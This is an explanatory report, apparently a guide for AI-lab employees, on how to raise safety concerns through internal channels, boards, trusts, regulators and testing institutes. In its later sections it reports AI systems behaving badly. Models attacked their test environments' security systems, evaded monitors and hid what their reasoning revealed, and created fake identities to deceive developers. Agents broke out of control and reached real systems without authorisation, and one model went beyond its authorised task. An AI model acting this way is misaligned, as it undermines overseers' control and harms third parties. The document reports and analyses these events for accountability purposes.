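None of the nine companies in the 2026 index scored any points for measuring how well its reporting system works or for having an outsider certify it. Only Google DeepMind scored any points for an appeal process, and it got five out of 10.

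### The campaign to publish the policies

In October 2024, after the controversy over its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. AIWI launched a campaign in July 2025, with more than 35 signatories, to get the others to do the same. AIWI's *AI Companies* argues that staff and the public cannot judge a channel without reading its rules, and that publishing the rules would reveal no trade secrets. Transformer reported that one company, which it did not name, responded to AIWI's campaigning with a cease-and-desist letter.

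Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) welcomed it as the first such policy published without pressure from a scandal or regulator, but noted that Anthropic's rules on other misconduct remained private. By mid-2026 Google DeepMind and xAI still had no public policy, and Meta showed its policy only to the people it covered.

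The campaign also asks for evidence that the channels work: how many reports a company receives, how it resolves them, and how many people leave after making one. A low number of reports could mean that little is wrong or that nobody trusts the hotline, so interpreting the figures also requires staff surveys. The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft among the large companies that publish annual whistleblowing statistics. Anthropic has committed to monitoring compliance with its policy, but had not begun publishing regular results when AIWI reviewed it.

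AIWI's interviews suggest that many insiders do not know about their company's channel or do not trust it. One insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using it, rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers were automatically told when someone took training on internal whistleblowing. These accounts show why employees may not use a well-written policy, but they are not reliable evidence of how common distrust is, because people who talk to a whistleblower support group may be more suspicious than their colleagues.

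### How internal channels fail

Leaving a name off a report gives little protection if only four people saw the test result it describes. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who wrote an anonymous report, especially if only covered employees can use the channel, and notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try. The wording alone might identify the writer. AIWI lists press reports from February 2026 that OpenAI's security staff built a version of ChatGPT that compared news articles with internal messages and documents to find people who had access to leaked information. That tool was for press leaks, but a company could use the same method on an internal report.

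Someone reporting anonymously can make themselves harder to identify by leaving out details that only they would know, or by waiting until more colleagues have seen the result. But OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a vague report, and waiting leaves less time before a release.

A channel can also fail because the investigator answers to the person accused. AIWI could not tell from OpenAI's policy how independent the compliance office is of executives and company lawyers. At Anthropic, a report that the company has broken its safety framework goes to the executive responsible for that framework. This executive will understand the report, but may have approved the decision in question. Internal auditors could provide a check, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of 12 companies a score of zero for involving them.

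The pretraining researcher from the earlier example faces a different problem. At OpenAI, compliance staff could close the case after concluding that the right executives had considered the danger and decided to continue. That would be reasonable in one sense, because a compliance officer is badly placed to overturn the company's strategy. But the researcher would learn only that the company had followed its procedure, and still wouldn't know whether the danger was acceptable.

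Vague safety frameworks allow companies to close many other cases in the same way. The same assessment scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest at 34%. The scores cover companies' written promises, not whether they kept them. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, so an employee will struggle to prove that a company broke its promise.

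Reporting internally can also expose someone to retaliation. AIWI cites a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first. This does not show that internal reporting causes most retaliation, because about three-quarters of the people who won SEC awards in 2021 had also reported internally first, and a company can hardly punish someone for a report it does not know about. But the figure is a good reason not to treat the hotline as the safe option.

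A company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court unless a law supports it. The US Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty* that, for securities fraud, the Dodd-Frank Act protects people from retaliation only if they have also reported to the SEC. AIWI therefore recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern internally. The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI may make this precaution more appealing.

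## Taking a concern to a board, safety committee or trust

Unlike a compliance office, a board can overrule the executives who rejected an employee's warning. AI companies have also set up committees, councils and trusts to oversee safety. Some can only advise, some can delay a release, and a few can replace directors, who can then replace the chief executive. Replacing directors can take months, so it is little help to an employee worried about a release next week.

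### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's business belongs to OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group. OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, after a year of reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general announced, the Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the company's mission and not its shareholders' returns.

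The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board is the body most relevant to a risk warning. According to OpenAI (2024), it could at first only make recommendations to the full board, and Sam Altman was one of its leaders. Later that year the company removed Altman from the committee and made it an oversight body that, Peters reported, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The 2025 terms also let the committee halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reported that the committee had four members and was led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release.

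The committee depends heavily on the company for information. Executives brief it on safety evaluations before major releases. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* also promised the committee regular reports on current and future models and regular contact with the safety and security teams. Kolter may attend OpenAI Group's board meetings as an observer. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework let the committee demand further reports and let the board reverse executives' decisions.

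Executives still make the first decision on a release. Company leaders choose the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and it must record why it accepts the risk of any model it does deploy. The safety committee sees material changes to the framework "for oversight", but the framework does not require it to approve them.

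A power to halt releases also does not cover dangers that arise during training, testing or internal use. In some cases the framework covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, but only for the risk that they get around human oversight. A veto on releases would not have stopped the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An employee worried about a test or a training run would have to ask the committee to use its more general authority over safety practices.

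Independence is harder to judge, because the OpenAI Foundation calls itself a separate organisation but Bret Taylor chairs both its board and OpenAI Group's. The 2025 terms gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who do not sit on the company's board. The Foundation has appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He once led alignment research at OpenAI, has evaluated frontier models for the US government, and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He should be able to question a briefing in detail, but he is only a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board.

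### Anthropic's trust and Google DeepMind's councils

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, as the company described it in 2023, has five trustees who hold no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The trust owns a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors, and the number it can elect is due to grow to a majority over time. It chose Jay Kreps, a software executive, as a director in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

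The trust does not decide whether to release a model. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the framework, decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead with a release, they had to share their decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the trust. The trustees could object, but to stop the release they would have had to persuade the directors or begin replacing them.

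Shareholders can also take away the trust's power. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. The company has since gone public, so anyone who plans to rely on the trust should check the charter it filed for its listing.

Google DeepMind has no comparable outside body. Senior executives co-chair its Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research and products against Google's AI principles. Its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, concentrates on extreme risks from very capable AI. Under the 2025 safety framework, these councils or another Google governance body would review and approve the plan for handling a model that reached a dangerous level of capability. That gives the councils influence, but their members work for the company they are checking. The board of Alphabet, Google's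 parent company, holds the legal authority, and Alphabet's two founders control most of the shareholder votes.

| Body | Who chooses its members | Main power | How staff can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders | Recommends whether to release | Compliance staff can refer a concern |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Foundation board | Can halt a release | Referral, or its regular contact with safety teams |
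| OpenAI Foundation board | Its existing directors | Replaces OpenAI Group's directors | Compliance staff can refer a concern to a committee |
| Anthropic's board | The trust and other shareholders | Can replace the chief executive | Published policy names only executives |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its existing trustees | Elects and removes some directors | Published policy names only executives |
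| Google DeepMind's councils | The company | Review and approve safety plans | Whistleblowing policy is private |

Without a direct route to the board, an executive who has rejected a warning may also control whether it goes any higher. SB 53's quarterly briefings may reach directors too late, but directors' names are public, so an employee can always write to one.

Legal protection for these reports is less clear. SB 53 protects a covered employee's report to a person with authority over them, and a company director seems to fit that description. A trustee of Anthropic's trust may not, because the trust can remove directors but does not manage staff. Members of OpenAI's committee fall between the two, because they belong to a separate non-profit that controls the employer. It would be sensible to ask a lawyer before sending confidential material to a trustee or committee member.

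### The crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The four were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and Ilya Sutskever, who was also the company's chief scientist. The board said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, but gave no examples.

Toner, a researcher on AI policy, said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that nobody had told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT, which directors learned of on Twitter. She also said Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. According to her, he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could not tell how well these were working.

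In 2025, Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal how one such gap came to light. Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before the model's release without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. OpenAI's independent directors found out only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned the test. The directors were entitled to this information but did not know to ask for it.

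Later warnings came from much more senior staff. Sutskever testified in 2025 that, as chief scientist, he had written a 52-page memo about Altman at the independent directors' request, drawing mostly on screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent it as a disappearing e-mail because he feared it would leak. Given his caution, a junior researcher could reasonably be wary of writing to the board too.

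Altman returned within five days of his dismissal. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire him and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

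People disagree about whether this was a dispute over safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had removed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that they had acted within their authority but that his conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. Taylor cited them in response to Toner's interview.

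These accounts can be reconciled. Toner's complaint was mostly that directors could not rely on what they were told, and a board can reach that conclusion without objecting to any particular model. Unreliable information would still be a safety problem, because a board cannot oversee safety processes if it is misinformed about them.

The reversal showed that a board's legal authority gives it little power if the staff and a rich partner can rebuild the company somewhere else. The board might still have won a smaller dispute. Few employees would threaten to resign over a three-week delay for more tests, particularly if directors published their reasons. Instead, the board tried to remove a popular chief executive without warning and then failed to explain why, which made it much easier for staff to side with him.

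### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, had taken a concern to the board, as he described in a podcast interview that June. His internal memo argued that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign states from stealing its model weights or its most important technical secrets. He first showed it to colleagues and some of the company's leaders, then sent it to several directors after what he called a major security incident.

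By his account, the directors pressed executives about security, and the executives were angry with him. He said human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. OpenAI later dismissed him, citing the brainstorming document he had sent to outside researchers. He replied that he had removed sensitive material from it and that sharing such documents for feedback was normal at the company.

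An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, but that they "did not lead to his separation". She also disputed his description of the company's security, and said that OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. If so, directors already knew about the breach, though they may not have known that an employee thought the company was still vulnerable.

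The two sides disagree about why OpenAI dismissed him. But if OpenAI did warn him in writing for contacting directors, it treated an approach to its own board as misconduct, whatever the reason for the later dismissal. That would discourage others from approaching the board. The document could settle why OpenAI warned him, but neither side has published it.

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, the memo seems to have worked as a warning, because directors read it and questioned management. He had also gone to the company's leaders first and offered evidence on a subject that directors could take up without deciding how dangerous AI is. He still lost his job, and California had not yet passed SB 53.

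### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The Associated Press attributed the decision to concerns voiced by the company's researchers (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures*, 2026). The decision is one of the clearest public examples of internal warnings helping to stop a release.

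Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the company's decision in a statement quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. Jain said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done. The Wall Street Journal had reported that it was also more deceptive. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI would keep using the same base model for later versions while it worked on these faults.

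It is not publicly known which body decided. Associated Press, Stanciuc and Jackson all describe the decision as OpenAI's and quote or cite Jain, but none mentions the Safety and Security Committee. Under OpenAI's usual procedure, executives decide based on advice from safety staff, and the committee can step in if it disagrees. Executives therefore probably shelved the model themselves, which left the committee with nothing to veto. But the committee could have pressed them privately, and its proceedings are confidential.

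How much hope an employee should place in the committee depends on who made the decision. A veto by the committee would show that it can stop a release that executives want. If executives made the decision, the case shows that safety staff can persuade leaders who are already willing to listen. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show what would happen with leaders who weren't willing.

OpenAI's leaders had other reasons to be cautious that week. The company had just paused training of its most capable models, after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. A White House meeting about AI was due the next day. Jackson also noted signs that investors were reacting badly to news about unsafe models. The researchers' concerns may have been decisive, but executives heard them at an unusually receptive time.

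The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, shows how hard it can be for directors to judge a release. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The framework required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI then confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was at the critical level, but judged the new safeguards sufficient and released it on 3 September.

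The company's own tests supported that decision. In one, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with disallowed hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier model.

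Other results were less comforting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in simulations Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks more often than previous OpenAI models, for example by creating fake identities to deceive developers. Jackson notes that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, although it also attacked targets it said were real.

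These findings do not necessarily contradict OpenAI's, since the tests measured different behaviour. But a committee that saw only OpenAI's results would have thought better of the model than one that also saw the institute's.

### Whether boards can resist commercial pressure

Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. A developer that delays a model may lose customers to a rival with a similar one. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected companies further behind to have even stronger reasons to ignore safety concerns. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI itself has argued that a developer holding back alone can lose ground.

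Pressure can also change the standards that a board is supposed to enforce. A clause in OpenAI's safety framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed. The clause is defensible, because a safeguard at one company prevents less harm if the same capability is available elsewhere. But it also lets the least careful developer give the others a reason to relax their safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI began revising the framework again in August 2026.

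Racing companies can still hold some things back. OpenAI shelved one model and delayed another in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs until late August. Its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin. In April, Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from the public because it judged it too dangerous. *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) describes how Anthropic instead gave access to about a dozen partners, then to around 40 more organisations, and to 150 by June.

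These cases are weaker evidence about boards. As far as outsiders can tell, executives made all of these decisions, and no public case shows a safety committee stopping a release that executives wanted. The only time a board is known to have overruled management on something important, in November 2023, the board lost. Committees may have won arguments that nobody has reported, but an employee cannot count on that.

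Outside pressure may also explain some of the restraint. TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI announced its slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against companies that failed to slow down. If executives were responding to politicians, they could still have used internal warnings to decide what to fix, but such warnings might achieve less once political attention fades.

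Toner called OpenAI's pause a positive sign in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and argued that companies should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than delay for a fixed period. The same article reported that several senior safety and ethics staff had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems. Such departures could make the committee less effective, since it relies on those teams to tell it when a briefing is incomplete.

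An employee who approaches directors is most likely to succeed by asking for something that burdens the company little compared with the risk. For example, a committee can order the missing test on the release version and a four-day wait for the result without starting a fight over the company's future. The pretraining researcher who wants all training to stop is asking for much more, and directors who agreed would probably have to replace the chief executive to get it. That researcher could still ask the board to put in writing what evidence would make it halt a training run, so that staff could cite that standard when the evidence appears.

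## Reporting to regulators and government AI safety institutes

An employee who wants a company to stop doing something needs a government body that can enforce the law against the company. One who wants experts to check a worrying test result may do better going to a testing institute. However, the two best-known institutes, in the United States and Britain, have no widely known channel for company insiders.

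### California's attorney general

California's attorney general runs a whistleblower hotline, whose staff refer each call to the appropriate authority for review. The state's Labor Code requires that the caller's identity be kept confidential during the initial review. LawAI says that the state's external channels have no confidentiality requirement. That claim seems too strong for the hotline, but what protects the caller's name after the initial review is much less clear.

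The office's expertise in AI is recent. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, reported that the office was hiring an AI expert. They also cited a survey of frontier lab employees in which no respondent had much confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The survey is only weak evidence about employees in general, because Ganz and Koch did not say how many people answered and it came from AIWI, which Koch founded.

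LawAI doubts that the attorney general has a clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken the law. A report is therefore more useful if it names the law the company may have broken.

The office has shown that it will use its powers against a frontier developer. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, and on 30 September his office demanded more information (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public.

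An OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations. The case began with an incident that OpenAI itself had announced, and no insider's report is publicly known to have prompted it.

The lawsuit rests on California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition claim carries a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53. The nuisance claim could matter more to people with risk warnings, because if the courts accept that developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards is a public nuisance, the attorney general could act on some dangers even when no AI law has been broken.

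### California's Office of Emergency Services

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) collects reports of critical safety incidents. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit them confidentially. Under SB 53, a report should include the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved a model in internal use. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law (LegiScan, *Bill Text*).

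An insider can use the portal, but it suits accidents better than warnings because critical safety incidents mostly involve harm that has already happened. LawAI finds it odd that SB 53 has companies report incidents to OES but does not list OES among the recipients for a covered employee's warning about catastrophic risk. An employee can still report a violation of law to OES because it is a government agency.

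OES can pass a report to the governor, the legislature or other agencies, but LawAI finds that it has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Ganz and Koch think the office could have more influence by specifying what developers' risk assessments must cover, which would leave companies less room to choose what they examine. The office is also gaining some expertise. Someone who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, has since joined it.

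Few official figures exist yet on reports from AI insiders. SB 53 requires both OES and the attorney general to publish anonymised annual summaries of the reports they review, starting in January 2027. The OES summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, according to the text on CounselStack. Someone who used the portal may therefore be unable to tell from the summary what happened to their report.

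### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. An insider can write in any official EU language, attach documents and withhold their name. The tool encrypts the report and gives the sender a private inbox, where the office can send updates and ask questions without learning who the sender is. Being able to ask questions matters for AI because an investigator will often need to know how a test worked.

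The office employs technical specialists and can draw on a panel of independent scientists, who can formally alert it to serious risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

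The Commission has more direct power over a model than any other body described here, but that power depends on the developer's business in Europe. It could keep a dangerous model away from European customers, while an order to stop training the model in San Francisco would be much harder to justify or enforce. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, recommends consulting a lawyer before contacting any outside authority. This is especially sensible for someone in California who wants to send confidential documents to Brussels.

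### The Securities and Exchange Commission and Federal Trade Commission

The SEC has the most developed system for individual reports. An insider can submit a tip online or on a paper form. The tip can be anonymous, but an anonymous whistleblower needs a lawyer to be eligible for an award. The SEC generally may not reveal information that could identify a whistleblower, but it may have to do so in a court case. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects.

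SEC investigators can compel testimony and documents, and the agency can fine companies, including private ones, that mislead investors. The investigators are experts in finance, and the agency received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, more than half of them from two people. A tip about AI should therefore start with the false statement, who relied on it and which document contradicts it, and only then explain how the model works. OpenAI employees complained to the SEC in 2024 about the company's contracts.

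The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Its main public channel is a consumer complaint website that feeds a database shared with other law enforcement agencies. The FTC does not resolve individual complaints and pays no rewards. It employs technologists and can compel documents, so it can investigate a company that tells customers a model is safer than it is. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball, October 2026) cites reports that the FTC was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

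### Shane Jones's letters about Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, wrote to the FTC in March 2024 about Copilot Designer, the company's AI image generator. He had been testing it in his own time since December 2023 and found that it produced violent and sexualised pictures, sometimes from prompts that did not ask for them.

Jones had first reported the problem inside Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI, the maker of the underlying model. He heard nothing back, so he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw the model. He deleted the letter when Microsoft's lawyers told him to. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general, claiming to have found a way around the model's safeguards. Microsoft and OpenAI both said his technique did not bypass their safety systems.

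He sent his March letters to the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, and to Microsoft's board. By then he was asking only for clearer warnings and an adult age rating, after Microsoft refused to take the tool down until it had better safeguards. The Android app was rated suitable for everyone. His complaint therefore raised a question familiar to the FTC, whether a company had misdescribed a product to consumers, and the agency could test the product itself.

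The FTC confirmed that it had received the letter but would not comment further, and no public enforcement action followed. Within days of CNBC's report on the letters, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts that Jones had identified, though CNBC could still produce violent images with others. Jones had complained internally for three months without getting these changes, so publicity is the most likely explanation. The letter to the FTC may have helped by giving journalists an official document to report on.

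### A tip that led to sanctions

No AI insider's report to a regulator is publicly known to have led to a penalty or an order. A better-documented example comes from the blood-testing company Theranos. In September 2015, Erika Cheung, who had worked in its laboratory, emailed the federal agency that certifies clinical laboratories and described unreliable tests and disregard for quality controls.

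Inspectors arrived unannounced within days. They found more problems than they had time to examine, and returned in November. In January 2016 the agency told Theranos that its practices put patients in immediate jeopardy. That July it revoked the laboratory's certificate and banned Elizabeth Holmes, the company's founder, from running a laboratory for two years. Theranos closed its laboratories in October.

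The Wall Street Journal published its first exposé while the inspection was under way, so the outcome can't be credited to Cheung's tip alone. The agency also had advantages that AI enforcers mostly lack: detailed standards for what a laboratory must do, staff who knew how to check them, a right to enter the building and the power to close it. Even so, it took ten months to revoke the certificate, and an AI company could train and release several models in that time.

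### Institutes that test and advise

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, particularly for risks to national security such as hacking and biological weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and does similar work. Both have specialists who could understand a frontier model's test results better than most regulators, but neither can order a company to do anything.

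Without a dedicated channel, an insider would have to contact staff directly or use a general address, with no promised response time and no published procedure for protecting their name. Freedom of information laws exempt many confidential business records, but that exemption does not necessarily keep the company from learning who sent the report. An insider should ask how the institute would handle a report before sending details, especially because both institutes depend on developers' cooperation and may want to discuss the matter with the company.

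There is no public record of how either institute has handled a report from an individual, but one of AISI's own findings shows what such a body can do with evidence. In a test of hacking ability, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice then.

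AISI published its findings on 4 August 2026 and has since stopped enabling internet access by default. Anthropic investigated the model's behaviour and explained it in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October alongside an independent report. AISI could not have compelled Anthropic to respond or to change the model. An insider's evidence might lead to a similar response if AISI could reproduce it, because AISI could then publish its own result without naming the insider.

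### Incident reports that companies must file

Developers also have to report certain incidents themselves. Kodama and Chen list the reporting deadlines for California, for New York under the RAISE Act, and for companies that have signed the EU's code of practice, which sets out a way to comply with the AI Act.

| Rules | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
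| SB 53 | Incident posing imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

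Under the EU code, a company that reports an incident must also explain the chain of events and the root cause, send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California also requires large developers to send OES summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

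Ganz and Koch point out that SB 53 does not make developers report the specifics of a risk from a released model until it has caused harm. An employee can report earlier, when a test suggests that something might go wrong. Employees who want to report that their company failed to disclose an incident may not know whether it did. LawAI expects this uncertainty to encourage developers to tell staff when they have reported an incident, so that nobody reports it again unnecessarily.

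An official who receives only the company's account has to trust its search for problems, even if the company is honest. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. That search had missed some of the relevant files, and Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts for the evaluator METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

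### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Independent evaluators can see unpublished evidence without a leak or a subpoena if the company agrees. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developer did not intend) as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR read the internal version, which included material that Anthropic had withheld from the public.

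In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

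After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Readers learned this conclusion but could not see the examples. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the draft.

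The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so they could not look for evidence the company had missed. METR had much more access for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which it published in November. Anthropic gave METR extensive other data and could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR again judged the catastrophic risk to be low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research.

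This arrangement gives employees a comparatively safe way to get evidence to outsiders. Someone worried about a test result can ask, in writing, for the company to include it in the material it gives an evaluator. If a manager refuses, the refusal may itself be worth reporting. But Ganz and Koch note that SB 53 does not protect evaluators who take an ignored concern to a regulator, and that confidentiality agreements can forbid them to do so.

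### When a regulator is a good choice

Giving regulators dangerous details, such as prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, is safer than making them public. An agency can also use one person's partial evidence to find much more. A researcher who knows of one escaped agent could tell the attorney general where the logs are, and a subpoena could uncover other escaped agents the researcher had never heard of. If California's account is right, OpenAI disclosed about three times as many incidents to investigators as it had to the public.

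A narrow mandate can waste that advantage. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, regards its failure to cover OpenAI's hack as a mistake. Before the bill passed, legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The attorney general therefore cannot extend SB 53 to cover a new danger, but can try older laws, as the office has against OpenAI.

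Bonta's lawsuit came less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. That is quick for a case of this size but far too slow for the engineer in the earlier example, whose company plans to release an incompletely tested model within two weeks. A court can issue an emergency order, but someone must first persuade the agency to request one and the judge to grant it. Enforcement works better against a practice that will continue for months, or a statement that investigators can still prove false after a release.

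Politics can also determine what happens to a report. President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. In its AI plan that July, his administration told the agency to review earlier investigations for theories that might burden AI innovation. In December the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool. Such changes make an agency's response harder to predict, though the reported inquiry into OpenAI and its rivals suggests they need not make the agency useless. California's attorney general and the European Commission do not answer to the president, so an insider with a suitable case can report to one of them instead.

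The pretraining researcher who objects to lawful training still has little that an enforcer could act on, unless California wins its argument about public nuisance. They could instead give an AI safety institute a specific prediction, such as how well they expect the next model to hack and which test would show it. If the company lets the institute test that model before release, the institute could check the prediction.

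## Testifying to legislatures

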